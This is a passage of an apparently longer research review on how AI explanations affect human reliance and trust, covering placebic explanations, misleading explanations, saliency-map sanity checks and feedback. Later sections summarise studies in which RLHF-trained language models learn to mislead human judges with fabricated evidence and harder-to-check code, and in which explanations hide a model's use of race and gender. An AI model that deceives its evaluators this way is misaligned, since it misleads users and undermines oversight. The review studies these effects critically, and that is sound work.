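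Their figures also show why acceptance bias isn't always comparable between studies. They counted only cases where a person's own answer differed from the AI's. Without explanations, people switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong, which gives an acceptance bias of about +0.63. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, the bias was negative in every condition. Part of the gap arises because Palod and colleagues counted every accepted answer, including ones people might have agreed with anyway.

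Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, measure how much each kind of mistake lowers people's scores. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's answer and the AI's answer, and chooses whichever answer is more likely to be right. They then require this decision-maker to follow the AI as often as real people did, but let it choose the best cases for doing so. Any drop in its score is the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little. The remaining gap between its score and people's actual score is the loss from following the AI on the wrong cases.

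Guo and colleagues applied this method to the law school questions from Bansal and colleagues. People followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance only a little. Following it on the wrong cases lowered their performance far more, and explanations did not significantly reduce either loss. The main calculation exaggerates what an ideal decision-maker could achieve, because it in effect lets her learn the correct answers from the data, but Guo and colleagues report that a more cautious version supported the same conclusions. If they are right, explanations that merely make people more sceptical would have brought little benefit on this task, because people needed help knowing when to be sceptical.

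### A more decisive experiment

A better version of the standard experiment would randomly assign people to conditions and report acceptance of the AI's right and wrong answers separately, along with discrimination and acceptance bias. It would also include a trust questionnaire, so researchers could check whether people who say they trust the AI more also accept more of its mistakes.

The hardest requirement to meet is a large number of wrong answers. If people accept about half of the wrong answers they see, each group would need to judge roughly 1,550 wrong answers to give the study an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point rise in acceptance. That is more than 15 times as many as in the experiment by Palod and colleagues. The number would be higher if each person tended to accept most answers or reject most answers.

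Small numbers also cause a mathematical problem. If someone sees four wrong answers and rejects them all, $F$ is zero and $z(F)$ is minus infinity. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes the usual correction, which adds a half to the number accepted and one to the total. This turns zero out of four into 10%, which greatly affects the result. *Interacting with fallible AI* uses a statistical model that estimates all participants' scores together and accounts for the extra uncertainty when there are fewer wrong answers than right ones.

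A longer experiment gives researchers more wrong recommendations to study without using a less accurate AI, which might make people suspicious and change how they treat its explanations. Tatasciore and colleagues gave each student 50 missions with each display, so a program that was right 80% of the time still made ten wrong recommendations per display.

Researchers also have to decide whether people should answer before they see the AI's answer. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people answered first, which shows whether the AI changed their minds. But answering first may itself reduce overreliance, as the experiments on forcing designs and apartment prices suggest, so an experiment in which everyone answers first could miss overreliance that would appear in ordinary use. Researchers could measure this effect by having a random half of the participants answer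 first.

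## Whether the content of an explanation matters or only its presence

Suppose the melanoma system's only explanation was "because the algorithm analysed the image". The dermatologist would learn nothing about the mole, but she might still trust the system more than if it had given no explanation. Buçinca and colleagues raised this possibility. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) describes it as people taking an explanation for "a general sign of competence" and then following the AI without much checking.

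A good test of whether an explanation's content affects trust needs to compare people who see no explanation, people who see an empty or random one, and people who see a real one. If only presence matters, the empty explanation should raise trust as much as the real one. If people read explanations, an empty one should not raise trust, and an obviously bad one might lower it.

### The copy-machine experiment

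The best-known evidence that an empty reason can work comes from outside AI research. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), a researcher approached 120 people at a university copying machine and asked to go first. Some people heard only "May I use the Xerox machine?" Others also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"), which applies to anyone who wants to use the machine.

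The researcher asked to copy either five or 20 pages. Silicon Canals, a news site, explains that the favour counted as small if the researcher had fewer pages than the other person, and large if the researcher had more. These are the shares of people who agreed:

| Reason given | Small favour | Large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| Empty | 93% | 24% |
| Real | 94% | 42% |

For a small favour, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. Langer and colleagues took this as a sign that people can respond to the familiar pattern of a request followed by a reason without thinking about what the words mean. For a large favour, only the real reason helped. The experiment therefore suggests that people pay attention to the content of a reason only when they have more at stake.

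Popular accounts often leave out the second half of that result. Statmodeling's *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a statistics blog post, quotes one that presents the small-favour figures as a general finding about the word "because". Both reasons contained that word, as StatsChat's *Say the magic word?* (2024) points out, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the word from the effect of giving a reason. The groups were also small. The small-favour percentages fit groups of about 15 people, so the empty reason persuaded roughly five more people than no reason did.

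Later studies cast doubt on the result. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984) reports four follow-ups, three of them at copying machines. In the first, with 82 people, fewer agreed when the reason was within the requester's control, such as not wanting to wait, than when it was outside the requester's control, such as feeling ill. The next two did not reproduce the original pattern. People in these studies seem to have considered the reason even when the request was ordinary.

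Letting someone use a copying machine is also different from believing an AI. A stranger who gives any reason at all may sound more polite, which is good grounds for doing them a small favour but not for believing that a mole is a melanoma. The copy-machine result therefore can't show by itself that empty explanations cause overtrust in AI.

### Empty reasons and random highlights

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) adapted the experiment to a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people with a background in IT used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad. At lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives.

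One group saw no explanations. Another saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The third saw real ones, which described how the app used the mother's details to calculate her needs and how certain it was about a recommendation. Each group had ten people:

| Number of people who | No explanation | Empty | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
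| felt that they understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The empty explanations did about as well as the real ones on all three measures, although six people strongly agreed that they trusted the algorithm when the explanations were real, compared with three when they were empty. Eiband and colleagues ran no significance tests because the groups were small. They repeat another researcher's worry that a company might use an empty explanation "as a psychological tool to soothe users".

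However, one of the empty explanations promised people the best result with the recommended meal, "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The four people who chose the salad in the group with empty explanations all said that they wanted the best result for the mother. They may have been responding to that promise, which the group without explanations never saw. If so, the content of the explanation mattered, even though it gave no good reason to believe the promise.

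*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) reports a larger test, the experiment with fake hotel reviews in which the AI was far more accurate than people working alone. Each condition had 80 online workers, each judging 20 reviews. The AI gave its answer, and some workers also saw the ten words that had counted most towards it, in darker or lighter shades of blue. Others saw ten words picked at random.

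Workers followed the AI 78.7% of the time with the real highlights and 73.4% of the time with the random ones. Both rates were significantly higher than for workers who saw only the AI's answer, who followed it at most about 66% of the time, judging by the published accuracy scores. More than half of the highlights' effect therefore came from having any highlights at all, and the rest came from having the real ones.

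In the same task, Lai and Tan told some people that the AI was about 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss. These people followed it more often than people who were told nothing about its accuracy. When the message added that the AI was "correct 5 out of 10 times", agreement fell by about 10% and was no longer clearly higher than with no message. The result shows that people can take a discouraging detail as a recommendation until someone spells out what it means, though the detail here was an accuracy figure, not an explanation.

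Hotel reviews are a favorable case for the idea that an explanation's presence is enough, because hardly anyone knows how to recognize a fake review. One clue is the frequent use of "I" and "my", which few people would guess. A worker who sees a random word highlighted in blue can't easily tell that the computer's prediction didn't depend on it.

Even when people can't check an explanation, its form can matter. In a pilot experiment, Jakubik and colleagues asked 121 people to decide on 12 loan applications with help from an AI that was correct on eight of the 12. Some people saw a list of how important each factor was to the AI in general, which was the same for every applicant. Others saw the AI's forecast of how much money they would make or lose. People followed the AI more often with the forecasts than with the list or with no explanation, especially when it was wrong. If explanations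 worked only by making the AI seem competent, the list should have had this effect too. The forecasts may have been more persuasive because they expressed the AI's recommendation as a sum of money, although they came from the same model and so weren't independent evidence that it was right.

### Reasons that look wrong

*The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that a plainly bad explanation can harm a system's reputation, so explanations do not work only by being present. Sixty students watched a simulated classifier label 40 pictures as cats or dogs. Some saw red boxes around features people use to recognise the animal, such as its ears and snout. Others saw boxes around the background or a nondescript patch of fur, and a third group saw no boxes. The classifier was right on 95% of the pictures for half the students and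 on 70% for the rest.

The students then predicted whether the classifier would get each of 50 new pictures right. Those who had seen meaningless boxes expected significantly more mistakes than either other group. They also gave lower estimates when asked directly for the classifier's accuracy, but this difference was significant only against the group without boxes. Meaningful boxes did not raise expectations above those of students who saw no boxes.

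Nourani and colleagues treat the lower expectations as a misjudgement of the system, since the students had seen how often it was right. But a classifier that recognises dogs by the grass may well fail on new pictures, just as the wolf classifier that relied on snow would fail on a wolf indoors. The students could also see whether each picture showed a cat or a dog, so they could judge the classifier's competence without relying on its explanations. Nourani and colleagues measured only the students' expectations, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have followed the classifier's advice.

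Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023), in *Right, No Matter Why*, measured changes in belief about facts that people could not so easily check. They asked 300 Americans how sure they were that each of ten health statements was true or false, before and after seeing a simulated AI's verdict, which was wrong for half the statements. One group saw only the verdict, another also saw a plausible argument by ChatGPT, and a third also saw an implausible argument, which might be vague, support the opposite conclusion or mention cats when the statement was about humans.

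Averaged over the ten statements, 58% of people moved towards the AI's verdict when they saw it alone, 60% when it came with an implausible argument and 69% when it came with a plausible one. The implausible arguments barely changed the AI's influence, so the mere presence of a reason was not enough to increase it. People apparently ignored the bad reasons and were still swayed by the verdict, although 29% of those who saw them complained that the answers didn't match the questions.

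The plausible arguments did the most harm when the AI was wrong. Before the AI gave its verdict, most people were right about three of the five statements it would get wrong. Most were still right about all three after seeing the verdict alone. When the verdict came with implausible arguments, most people were wrong about one of the three, and when it came with plausible arguments, most were wrong about all three.

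Doctors also reacted to the content of explanations in an experiment on insulin doses. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, asked eight doctors to choose doses for 40 patients, first alone, then with an AI's recommended dose, and finally with an explanation as well, which listed how much factors such as recent blood-sugar readings had raised or lowered the recommended dose. The doctors' doses differed from those chosen by a panel of specialists by an average of 1.14 units when they worked alone, 1.01 with the AI's dose and 0.89 with the explanation as well. The improvement with the explanation could be due to chance, but the doctors became significantly more confident.

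In another test with ten cases, the researchers shuffled the reasons, so that a high blood-sugar reading might appear to have lowered the dose when it should raise it. Specialists checked that none of the shuffled reasons made medical sense by accident, and nobody told the doctors that anything was wrong. The benefit of the explanations shrank and in some cases became a loss, particularly among doctors with one to three years' experience. If the presence of a list had been enough, the shuffled lists would have helped as much as the real ones.

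It isn't clear what kind of harm the shuffled reasons did, because He and colleagues combined accuracy and confidence in a single score of their own. A doctor could lower the score by choosing a worse dose or by choosing the same dose with less confidence. It would be sensible to lose confidence in an AI whose reasons make no sense, but not to choose a worse dose because of them.

### Wrong reasons that look right

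People can also read an explanation carefully and believe something false as a result. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when an AI gives the right answer for the wrong reason. They asked 160 Americans to sort photographs of buildings into three architectural styles. A quarter worked alone, and the others saw the AI's answer with no explanation, a correct explanation or an incorrect one. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the explanations. The incorrect ones linked features visible in the photograph to the wrong style.

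The AI's answer was always right, so each person's score in this part is also the share of answers they followed. People followed the AI 92.5% of the time with correct explanations, 87.9% with none and 86.0% with incorrect ones. The difference between correct and incorrect explanations was significant, but the difference between incorrect explanations and none was not. The content of the explanation therefore affected how often people followed the AI. Trust ratings were nearly the same with correct and incorrect explanations (49% and 47% of the maximum) and slightly lower with the answer alone (45%), so they would not have revealed this effect. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that both correct and incorrect explanations raise trust, but report no significance test for these small differences.

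Afterwards, everyone sorted six more buildings without help. People who had read incorrect explanations got 63.3% right, compared with 72.5% for those who had read correct ones and 65.4% for those who had seen only the AI's answers. These differences could have been due to chance. All the groups that had AI help, including the one given incorrect explanations, did better than they had on a test at the start. But when people had to describe the three styles in their own words, those who had read incorrect explanations scored 54.6 out of 100, significantly lower than the 62.4 scored by people who had seen only the answers.

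Spitzer and colleagues call this a misinformation effect, after the finding that false details can distort a witness's memory. The evidence that people picked up false ideas about the styles is stronger than the evidence that they became worse at recognising them. Learning false ideas is a different harm from overreliance, since the AI's answers were always correct. A trainee dermatologist might make the right diagnoses with such a system and still learn the wrong signs of melanoma.

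Believable explanations don't always persuade people. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023), 80 people guessed whether old Eurovision songs had finished first or last, then saw an AI's guesses, which were right only half the time. One group also saw a bogus explanation for each of the AI's guesses. To produce these, the researchers picked a line of the lyrics at random and asked ChatGPT to explain the guess as if that line had influenced it most.

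Seven of the 40 people who saw bogus explanations switched to the AI's guess at least once, compared with ten of the 40 who saw none. This difference could easily be due to chance, and on average both groups switched in only 8% of the cases where they disagreed with the AI. Having to answer before seeing the AI's guess, a form of cognitive forcing, may have hidden an effect of the explanations.

The bogus explanations did not make people suspicious either. Some explanations praised the singer's delivery, even though the researchers had told participants that the AI knew only the title, artist, country and lyrics. Nobody mentioned the contradiction. Among the 31 people who completed a trust questionnaire, those who had seen the explanations reported slightly higher trust, but still distrusted the AI overall. Spillner and colleagues did not show any group genuine explanations, so they can't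 tell whether people would have reacted differently to those.

### Why explanations satisfy people

Psychologists have offered several accounts of why a poor explanation can feel good enough. They make different predictions about AI.

Rozenblit and Keil (2002) described an "illusion of explanatory depth". They asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then had them write out step by step how the devices work. People rated their understanding lower afterwards, because they had mistaken familiarity with the devices for knowledge of how they work. Applied to AI, this account predicts that even a thin explanation will make users feel that they understand the system, and that the feeling will fade if they have to use what they think they know.

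Both parts of that prediction have some support. In the nutrition experiment, eight out of ten people felt they understood the app after reading explanations that contained almost no information about it. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested the second part with SHAP explanations and found that non-technical users rated their understanding lower after the researchers had examined it. But this account is mainly about understanding, and someone can feel they understand an AI and still think it is wrong.

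Koehler (1991) reviewed experiments in which people explained why something might be true, such as why a certain team might win a match, and afterwards thought it more likely. In Koehler's account, people who explain a claim temporarily assume it is true and interpret the rest of the evidence on that assumption. A dermatologist who follows the AI's argument for melanoma might re-examine the mole as if it were a melanoma and find more signs of one. An explanation without content should not have this effect, because it gives her no argument to follow, and an argument for the opposite diagnosis should weaken the effect.

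This account fits the results on the health statements, where only plausible arguments made the AI more persuasive. Applying it to AI is still mostly an analogy, because the people in Koehler's review usually produced the explanations themselves, while users of an AI only read them. Palod and colleagues' comparison of one-sided and two-sided explanations comes closer to testing the account, and its result, though inconclusive, is in the predicted direction.

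Weisberg and colleagues (2008) gave people good and bad explanations of psychological findings, some with an irrelevant remark about brain scans. Non-experts found the bad explanations more satisfying when they included the remark. If this carries over to AI, technical-looking detail should make a poor explanation more acceptable. The random highlights in the hotel-review experiment are a reasonable test of this because they looked like the result of an analysis, and they did increase agreement. But Weisberg and colleagues told people that the psychological findings were true and asked only how good the explanations were, so their experiment doesn't show that irrelevant detail makes anyone believe a false claim.

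### When presence is enough

An explanation seems most likely to persuade users by its presence alone when they lose little by agreeing wrongly and have no standard for judging the reason given. Both conditions held for the hotel reviews, where a worker earned about two cents extra for each correct answer. The doctors choosing insulin doses and the students did have such a standard, since the doctors knew that high blood sugar calls for more insulin and the students knew that a dog isn't recognisable by the grass behind it.

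It is still unclear which of the two conditions matters more. The copy-machine experiment changed the stakes while keeping the reasons the same, but the AI experiments did not. Eiband and colleagues proposed testing empty explanations in high-risk decisions, such as medical ones. The insulin test partly does this, but the doctors had both more at stake and more knowledge than the hotel-review workers, so either difference could explain why the content mattered to them.

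Getting people to read explanations would not remove the risk of overtrust. Readers of the health statements were most likely to accept false verdicts when the arguments for them were good, and the people sorting buildings took in false ideas because they paid attention. The health statement results suggest that a well-written wrong explanation is more dangerous than an empty one, which would not be true if only presence mattered. Flawed reasoning traces from language models raise the same concern. A dermatologist would probably dismiss an outline drawn around healthy skin, but an outline around real black dots on a harmless mole would give her a reason to look closer and might make her more inclined to believe the AI.

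Experiments that compare an explanation only with no explanation can't separate the effect of its content from the effect of its presence. Eiband and colleagues recommend adding a group that sees an empty explanation, for the same reason that drug trials include a placebo. In the hotel-review experiment, the apparent benefit of choosing the right words fell to about five percentage points when measured against such a group.

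## Whether trust survives when the AI is often wrong

Random highlights made people follow the AI more often in the hotel-review experiment, so explanations might also keep people trusting an AI they shouldn't trust. Some AIs are often wrong, like a melanoma detector that mislabels 40 of every 100 moles. A doctor may learn from experience that this detector is poor. Other AIs are usually right but for bad reasons, like a detector that relies on surgeons' pen marks. It makes few mistakes in a clinic where surgeons mark suspicious moles, so a doctor will learn little about its flaw from using it there.

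Trust might survive frequent errors for several reasons. An explanation method can supply a justification for any answer the AI gives, and the justification can look sensible whatever the AI has learned. A user who can't check the answer has little else to go on, and she won't find out it was wrong unless someone tells her. If developers trained the AI on people's approval, its wrong answers may also be unusually convincing. There is some evidence for each of these points, but most experiments tested only one or two.

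### A reason for any answer

LIME's formula doesn't use the right answer, so the method highlights the patches that most supported "melanoma" whether or not the mole is a melanoma. An accurate explanation of a bad decision can still reveal the mistake, as the highlighted snow did with the wolf classifier. An explanation designed to make the answer sound good is less likely to reveal it.

Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Unexplainable*, showed how easy it is to produce such explanations. Their "AI" chose its answers at random. A simple program then searched real records for similar cases and reported the ones that supported the answer. When the system rated a 28-year-old woman's stroke risk as low, for example, the explanation was that 86.36% of people with similar values were also at low risk. If fewer than 60% of the similar cases agreed with the answer, the program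 instead listed details of the case that, if different, would supposedly have reversed the answer. The figures came from real data, but the explanations left out how many similar cases there were, and none of that data had influenced the answer.

Explanations can also look sensible when a model has learned nothing useful. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested heat-map methods on deliberately spoiled models. In one test, they replaced a trained classifier's learned numbers with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and drew new heat maps at each stage. In the other, they trained classifiers on shuffled labels, so the classifiers memorised their training pictures but could only guess at new ones. If a heat map shows what a model has learned, both tests should change it substantially.

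Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced almost the same maps no matter how much of the model was random. Grad-CAM passed both tests, so the result doesn't count against the method that skin cancer studies use most often. Plain gradients, which measure how much a slight change to each pixel would change the output, also passed.

A method that multiplies each pixel by its gradient gave a mixed result. In symbols, it computes

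$$\text{importance} = x \odot \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

where $x$ is the picture, $S$ is the model's score for the label and $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Wherever the picture is black, $x$ is zero, so the importance is zero too, whatever the model has learned. For a white digit on a black background, the map therefore traces the digit even if the gradients are noise. Randomising the model scrambled which pixels counted for the answer and which counted against it, but the outline of the object remained visible. Adebayo and colleagues warn that someone who judged such maps by eye could mistake them for real explanations. They also found that an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using any model, produced pictures much like some of the heat maps.

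*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later defended guided backpropagation, one of the methods that had failed. It repeated the tests with pictures that contained more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation now passed, because its maps picked out the object that mattered and looked different when the model was random. The paper still accepts that a method whose maps don't depend on the model is useless for explaining it.

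Other researchers have found the same weakness in newer methods. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which standard brain-scan analyses found regions in a dead salmon that seemed to predict social emotions. According to the paper, feature attributions and several newer techniques for inspecting neural networks can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) raises the problem for sparse autoencoders, which split a language model's internal activity into patterns that people can interpret. It notes that a random network still does some basic computation, such as preserving structure in its input, so the patterns may be real even if the model didn't learn them.

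The evidence above is about explanation methods, not about whether explanations lead users to trust a poor model. That seems to depend on whether users can judge the model's answers for themselves.

### Answers that people can and can't check

Sadeghi and colleagues tested their random system on 162 people. Each person judged eight cases from two of three subjects: a person's risk of stroke, whether it would rain the next day somewhere in Australia, and whether a water sample was safe to drink. The researchers avoided cases with obvious clues and chose ones on which the system was right exactly half the time. People answered first, then saw the system's answer, with or without an explanation, and could change their own.

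Although the system's answers were random, people who saw explanations had about twice the odds of switching to its answer when it disagreed with them. The published estimates imply that they switched about 56% of the time, compared with 37% for people who saw no explanation. The result was only just statistically significant, with a plausible range for the odds ratio of 1.04 to 4.56. People who saw explanations also reported more trust in the system and more confidence in their final answers.

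Participants who were unsure of their first answer switched far more often than those who were confident. But explanations did not have a significantly larger effect on the unsure participants, as the researchers had expected.

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, found that explanations did nothing to raise people's trust. In their experiment, 286 people decided whether 15 tweets were offensive and then judged the same tweets again with a classifier's help. The classifier was right about 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. Some people saw highlights on the four words that had counted most towards its answer, some saw four random words highlighted, and others saw no highlights. This table gives their average score on a five-point trust questionnaire, and how often they switched from a right answer to the classifier's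 wrong one when they had the chance:

| Classifier's accuracy | Highlights | Reported trust | Switched to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | None | 3.0 | 6% |
| 97% | Random | 2.7 | 17% |
| 97% | Faithful | 2.7 | 36% |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 11% |
| 76% | Random | 2.2 | 13% |
| 76% | Faithful | 2.6 | 12% |
| 3% | None | 2.0 | 9% |
| 3% | Random | 2.0 | 7% |
| 3% | Faithful | 1.9 | 7% |

Reported trust depended mostly on accuracy. Highlights did not raise it for any of the classifiers, and random highlights significantly lowered it for the 76% classifier. People distrusted the worst classifier and seldom accepted its wrong answers, with or without highlights. They could easily tell that it was bad because they had already judged the same tweets themselves, and the researchers had used only tweets on which all the original annotators agreed. People even rated this classifier as less predictable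 than the best one, although it was the same design trained on reversed labels, and always doing the opposite of what it recommended would have been right about 97% of the time.

In Papenmeier and colleagues' study, people with the best classifier switched to its rare wrong answers six times as often when they saw faithful highlights as when they saw none, even though they reported slightly less trust in it. The difference was significant, but the estimate is rough because each person saw about one such error at most and each condition had only about 32 people. Papenmeier and colleagues call the behavioural results ambiguous. If the effect is real, explanations caused the most overreliance when the classifier was usually right.

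Sadeghi and colleagues argue that conflicting results like these depend on how easily people can judge an answer. On an easy task, people can judge a system by its answers, so explanations either make little difference or help expose mistakes. On a hard task, an explanation may be the best evidence they have. Fok and Weld's argument about verification leads to much the same prediction.

The two experiments fit this account, but their systems also differed in accuracy. The 76% classifier was right much more often than the random system, yet explanations did not raise people's trust in it, which suggests that task difficulty mattered more than the number of errors. But Sadeghi and colleagues tested only hard tasks and Papenmeier and colleagues only an easy one, so other differences between the experiments could also explain the results.

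However, being able to check an answer doesn't always protect people. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (2026), asked 218 people to rate six job applicants from their CVs. A system also gave each applicant a suitability score, which was accurate for three of them and 40% too low for the other three. Half of the participants saw bar charts of how five features, such as work experience and English skills, had affected the score. When a score was too low, the bars were too low as well. One chart showed an applicant's final grade counting heavily against them, although the CV on the same page gave an above-average grade. The researchers hoped that people would notice such contradictions and correct the score more.

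Participants trusted the system less when its scores were wrong (2.53 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.97 when they were right), and the charts made no clear difference to this. But people who saw the charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than people who didn't, by about a third of a standard deviation. The charts had no significant effect when the scores were accurate. An explanation can therefore move people towards a wrong answer even when they trust the system less. This finding needs to be repeated, because Hunsicker and colleagues made it in an exploratory analysis after their prediction that explanations would help people notice errors had failed.

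### Learning from experience

People who use a poor system for long enough might learn not to follow it. Zhang, Tong and colleagues, in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (2023), tested this with 47 people who each read 50 short biographies and chose each subject's profession. An AI suggested an answer for every biography and was right 80% of the time, with exactly one wrong suggestion in each block of five, so the researchers could track overreliance over the whole series. Some people also saw the words that LIME identified as most important. The paper doesn't mention any feedback on whether people's answers were right.

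Overreliance rose with experience. Among people who read all the biographies in one session, the fitted rate of agreement with wrong suggestions rose from just under half at the start to about 60% at the end. The average time per biography fell from about 24 seconds to 10. Overall agreement with the AI's suggestions rose by roughly 7 to 11 percentage points, so people seem to have become more willing to accept them without becoming better at judging them.

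Explanations had no significant effect on overreliance overall. Some participants read only five biographies at a time, with breaks of at least an hour. In that group, overreliance rose over the series for people who saw explanations and fell slightly for those who didn't. This is weak evidence that explanations can stop people from learning to ignore a system's mistakes, but each condition had only about a dozen people and the researchers advise caution. The general rise in overreliance could also have come from boredom, or from trust that grew while nothing contradicted it.

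Feedback apparently taught people in the book-review experiment by Bansal and colleagues to ignore the AI. In *AI Trust*, De Brito Duarte, Correia and colleagues (2023) also gave feedback after every decision, this time to players deciding which mushrooms to eat in a game. The 211 players judged 12 mushrooms with the help of an AI that was 96% accurate and another 12 with one that was 60% accurate. One group saw no explanations, another saw LIME's scores for features such as smell and colour, and a third saw counterfactuals.

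Players who saw LIME's scores followed the good AI 93% of the time and the poor one 75% of the time. Players without explanations followed each 84% of the time. The explanations seem to have helped people recognise the poor AI, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the argument for persistent trust. Feedback alone apparently made little difference over only 12 rounds. Because all players received feedback, we can't tell from this experiment whether the explanations would have helped without it. The counterfactuals had little effect on how often players followed either AI.

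Players who saw LIME's scores reported more trust in the AI than players who saw no explanations, rating it about half a point higher on a scale from 0 to 7 that covered traits such as reliability and competence. They did so for both the poor AI and the good one. De Brito Duarte and colleagues treat this as a sign that explanations lead people to rely too much on a poor system, but players who saw LIME's scores relied on the poor AI less. The higher ratings are better evidence of overtrust than of overreliance, though even the overtrust is uncertain because a direct question about trust showed no significant difference.

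The researchers also varied the stakes. In the high-stakes version of the game, a second poisonous mushroom killed the player's character. Players then reported less trust in the poor AI and were less willing to let it decide for them, but they followed its recommendations just as often.

### Training on human approval

With language models, unlike the systems discussed so far, the quality of the explanations is connected to how developers trained the AI. Many language models are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and further training rewards the first model for answers the second scores highly. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers because the answers sound right, this training rewards the model for sounding right.

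Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how well people could judge a model's answers before and after the model was trained with RLHF. In one task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right, after seeing the model's choice and argument. In the other, ten students who could program had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. Participants in both tasks earned more for judging correctly.

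The researchers tried two rewards for the reading task. One imitated people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and the other drew on general preferences between chatbots. For programming, they had too few human judgements to learn from, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, which is roughly how their participants checked programs.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training | Rise in approval of all answers |
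|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

People approved more answers after the training, but the models were hardly any more accurate. Together with the published error rates, these figures imply that nearly all of the extra approval went to wrong answers. In the first reading condition, people's judgements were wrong 58.5% of the time after the training, which is worse than random guessing.

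Before the training, the models' arguments for wrong answers were often easy to dismiss. In one, the model began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After the training, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more convincing. One reader agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. The models' programs also became harder to read, and wrong ones could pass every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless.

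This is strong evidence that training on approval can make wrong answers more convincing, but weaker evidence that explanations are responsible. The readers saw an argument both before and after the training, and nobody saw the answers alone. The programming result suggests the problem can occur without an explanation, because the students judged only the programs. The time limits made checking harder, and the models were small even for 2024, so the exact figures may not apply to current models.

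When the researchers rewarded correct answers directly, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The risk should therefore be greatest where developers can't reliably check answers and have to rely on people's opinions of them.

### Right for bad reasons

Explanations can also hide a fault in an AI that is usually right. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, studied a model that predicted whether defendants would flee or commit another crime if released on bail. It was 83% accurate but based its predictions partly on race and gender. The researchers asked 41 law students, all of whom reported at least some familiarity with bail decisions, whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Each student saw either the model's own rules or one of three explanations:

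| What the students saw | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 9.1% |
| An explanation that mentioned race and gender | 10% |
| An explanation that left them out | 70% |
| An explanation that left them out and added time in jail and missed court dates | 88% |

All three explanations gave the same prediction as the model in at least 97% of cases, so the misleading ones were very accurate by this common measure. An explanation can reproduce the model's predictions without mentioning race or gender because other facts about a defendant can carry much of the same information. The students had read a warning that the explanations showed only correlations.

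Almost nobody trusted the model when the explanation showed race and gender, so the students weren't responding to the mere presence of an explanation. They looked for the right fault, the model's use of race and gender, and their comments confirm that this mattered to them, but two of the explanations hid it. When six other students could explore different explanations of the model, including how it treated people of different races and genders, only one trusted it.

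The differences are large, but each group had only about ten students, and the students made no decisions about defendants. Every student saw an explanation or the rules along with the predictions, so the experiment doesn't show how much the misleading explanations raised trust compared with the predictions alone. It does show that such explanations could hide a fault that would have made most of the students reject the model.

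Feedback would not have helped the students much either. A judge who checked the model's predictions against what defendants later did would have found about five in six correct and seen no sign that the model had used race.

### When trust collapses

People seem to lose trust in an AI that is often wrong when they can recognise the right answer themselves, as they could with the tweets. When they can't, trust can survive even if the AI is no better than chance. Feedback should help then, but there is little evidence for this, because none of these experiments compared people with and without feedback on a task they could hardly judge.

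An AI that is right for bad reasons can keep people's trust even when they check its answers and get feedback. They will lose that trust only if they see an explanation faithful enough to reveal the bad reason, or cases where the reason stops working. For example, the pen-mark detector might start to miss melanomas in a clinic where surgeons don't mark the skin.

The hiring experiment suggests that explanations can still influence people after they lose trust in the AI. How much harm this does depends partly on the AI's accuracy, because below a break-even point people lose more than they gain by agreeing with it more often.

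A dermatologist would get feedback on only some of the AI's mistakes. If it calls a harmless mole a melanoma and she removes the mole, the laboratory report will reveal the error within days. If it calls a melanoma harmless and she sends the patient home, there is no laboratory report, and the patient may later see a different doctor. She could learn to doubt the AI when it diagnoses melanoma but still trust it when it calls a mole harmless, even though a missed melanoma is the more dangerous error.

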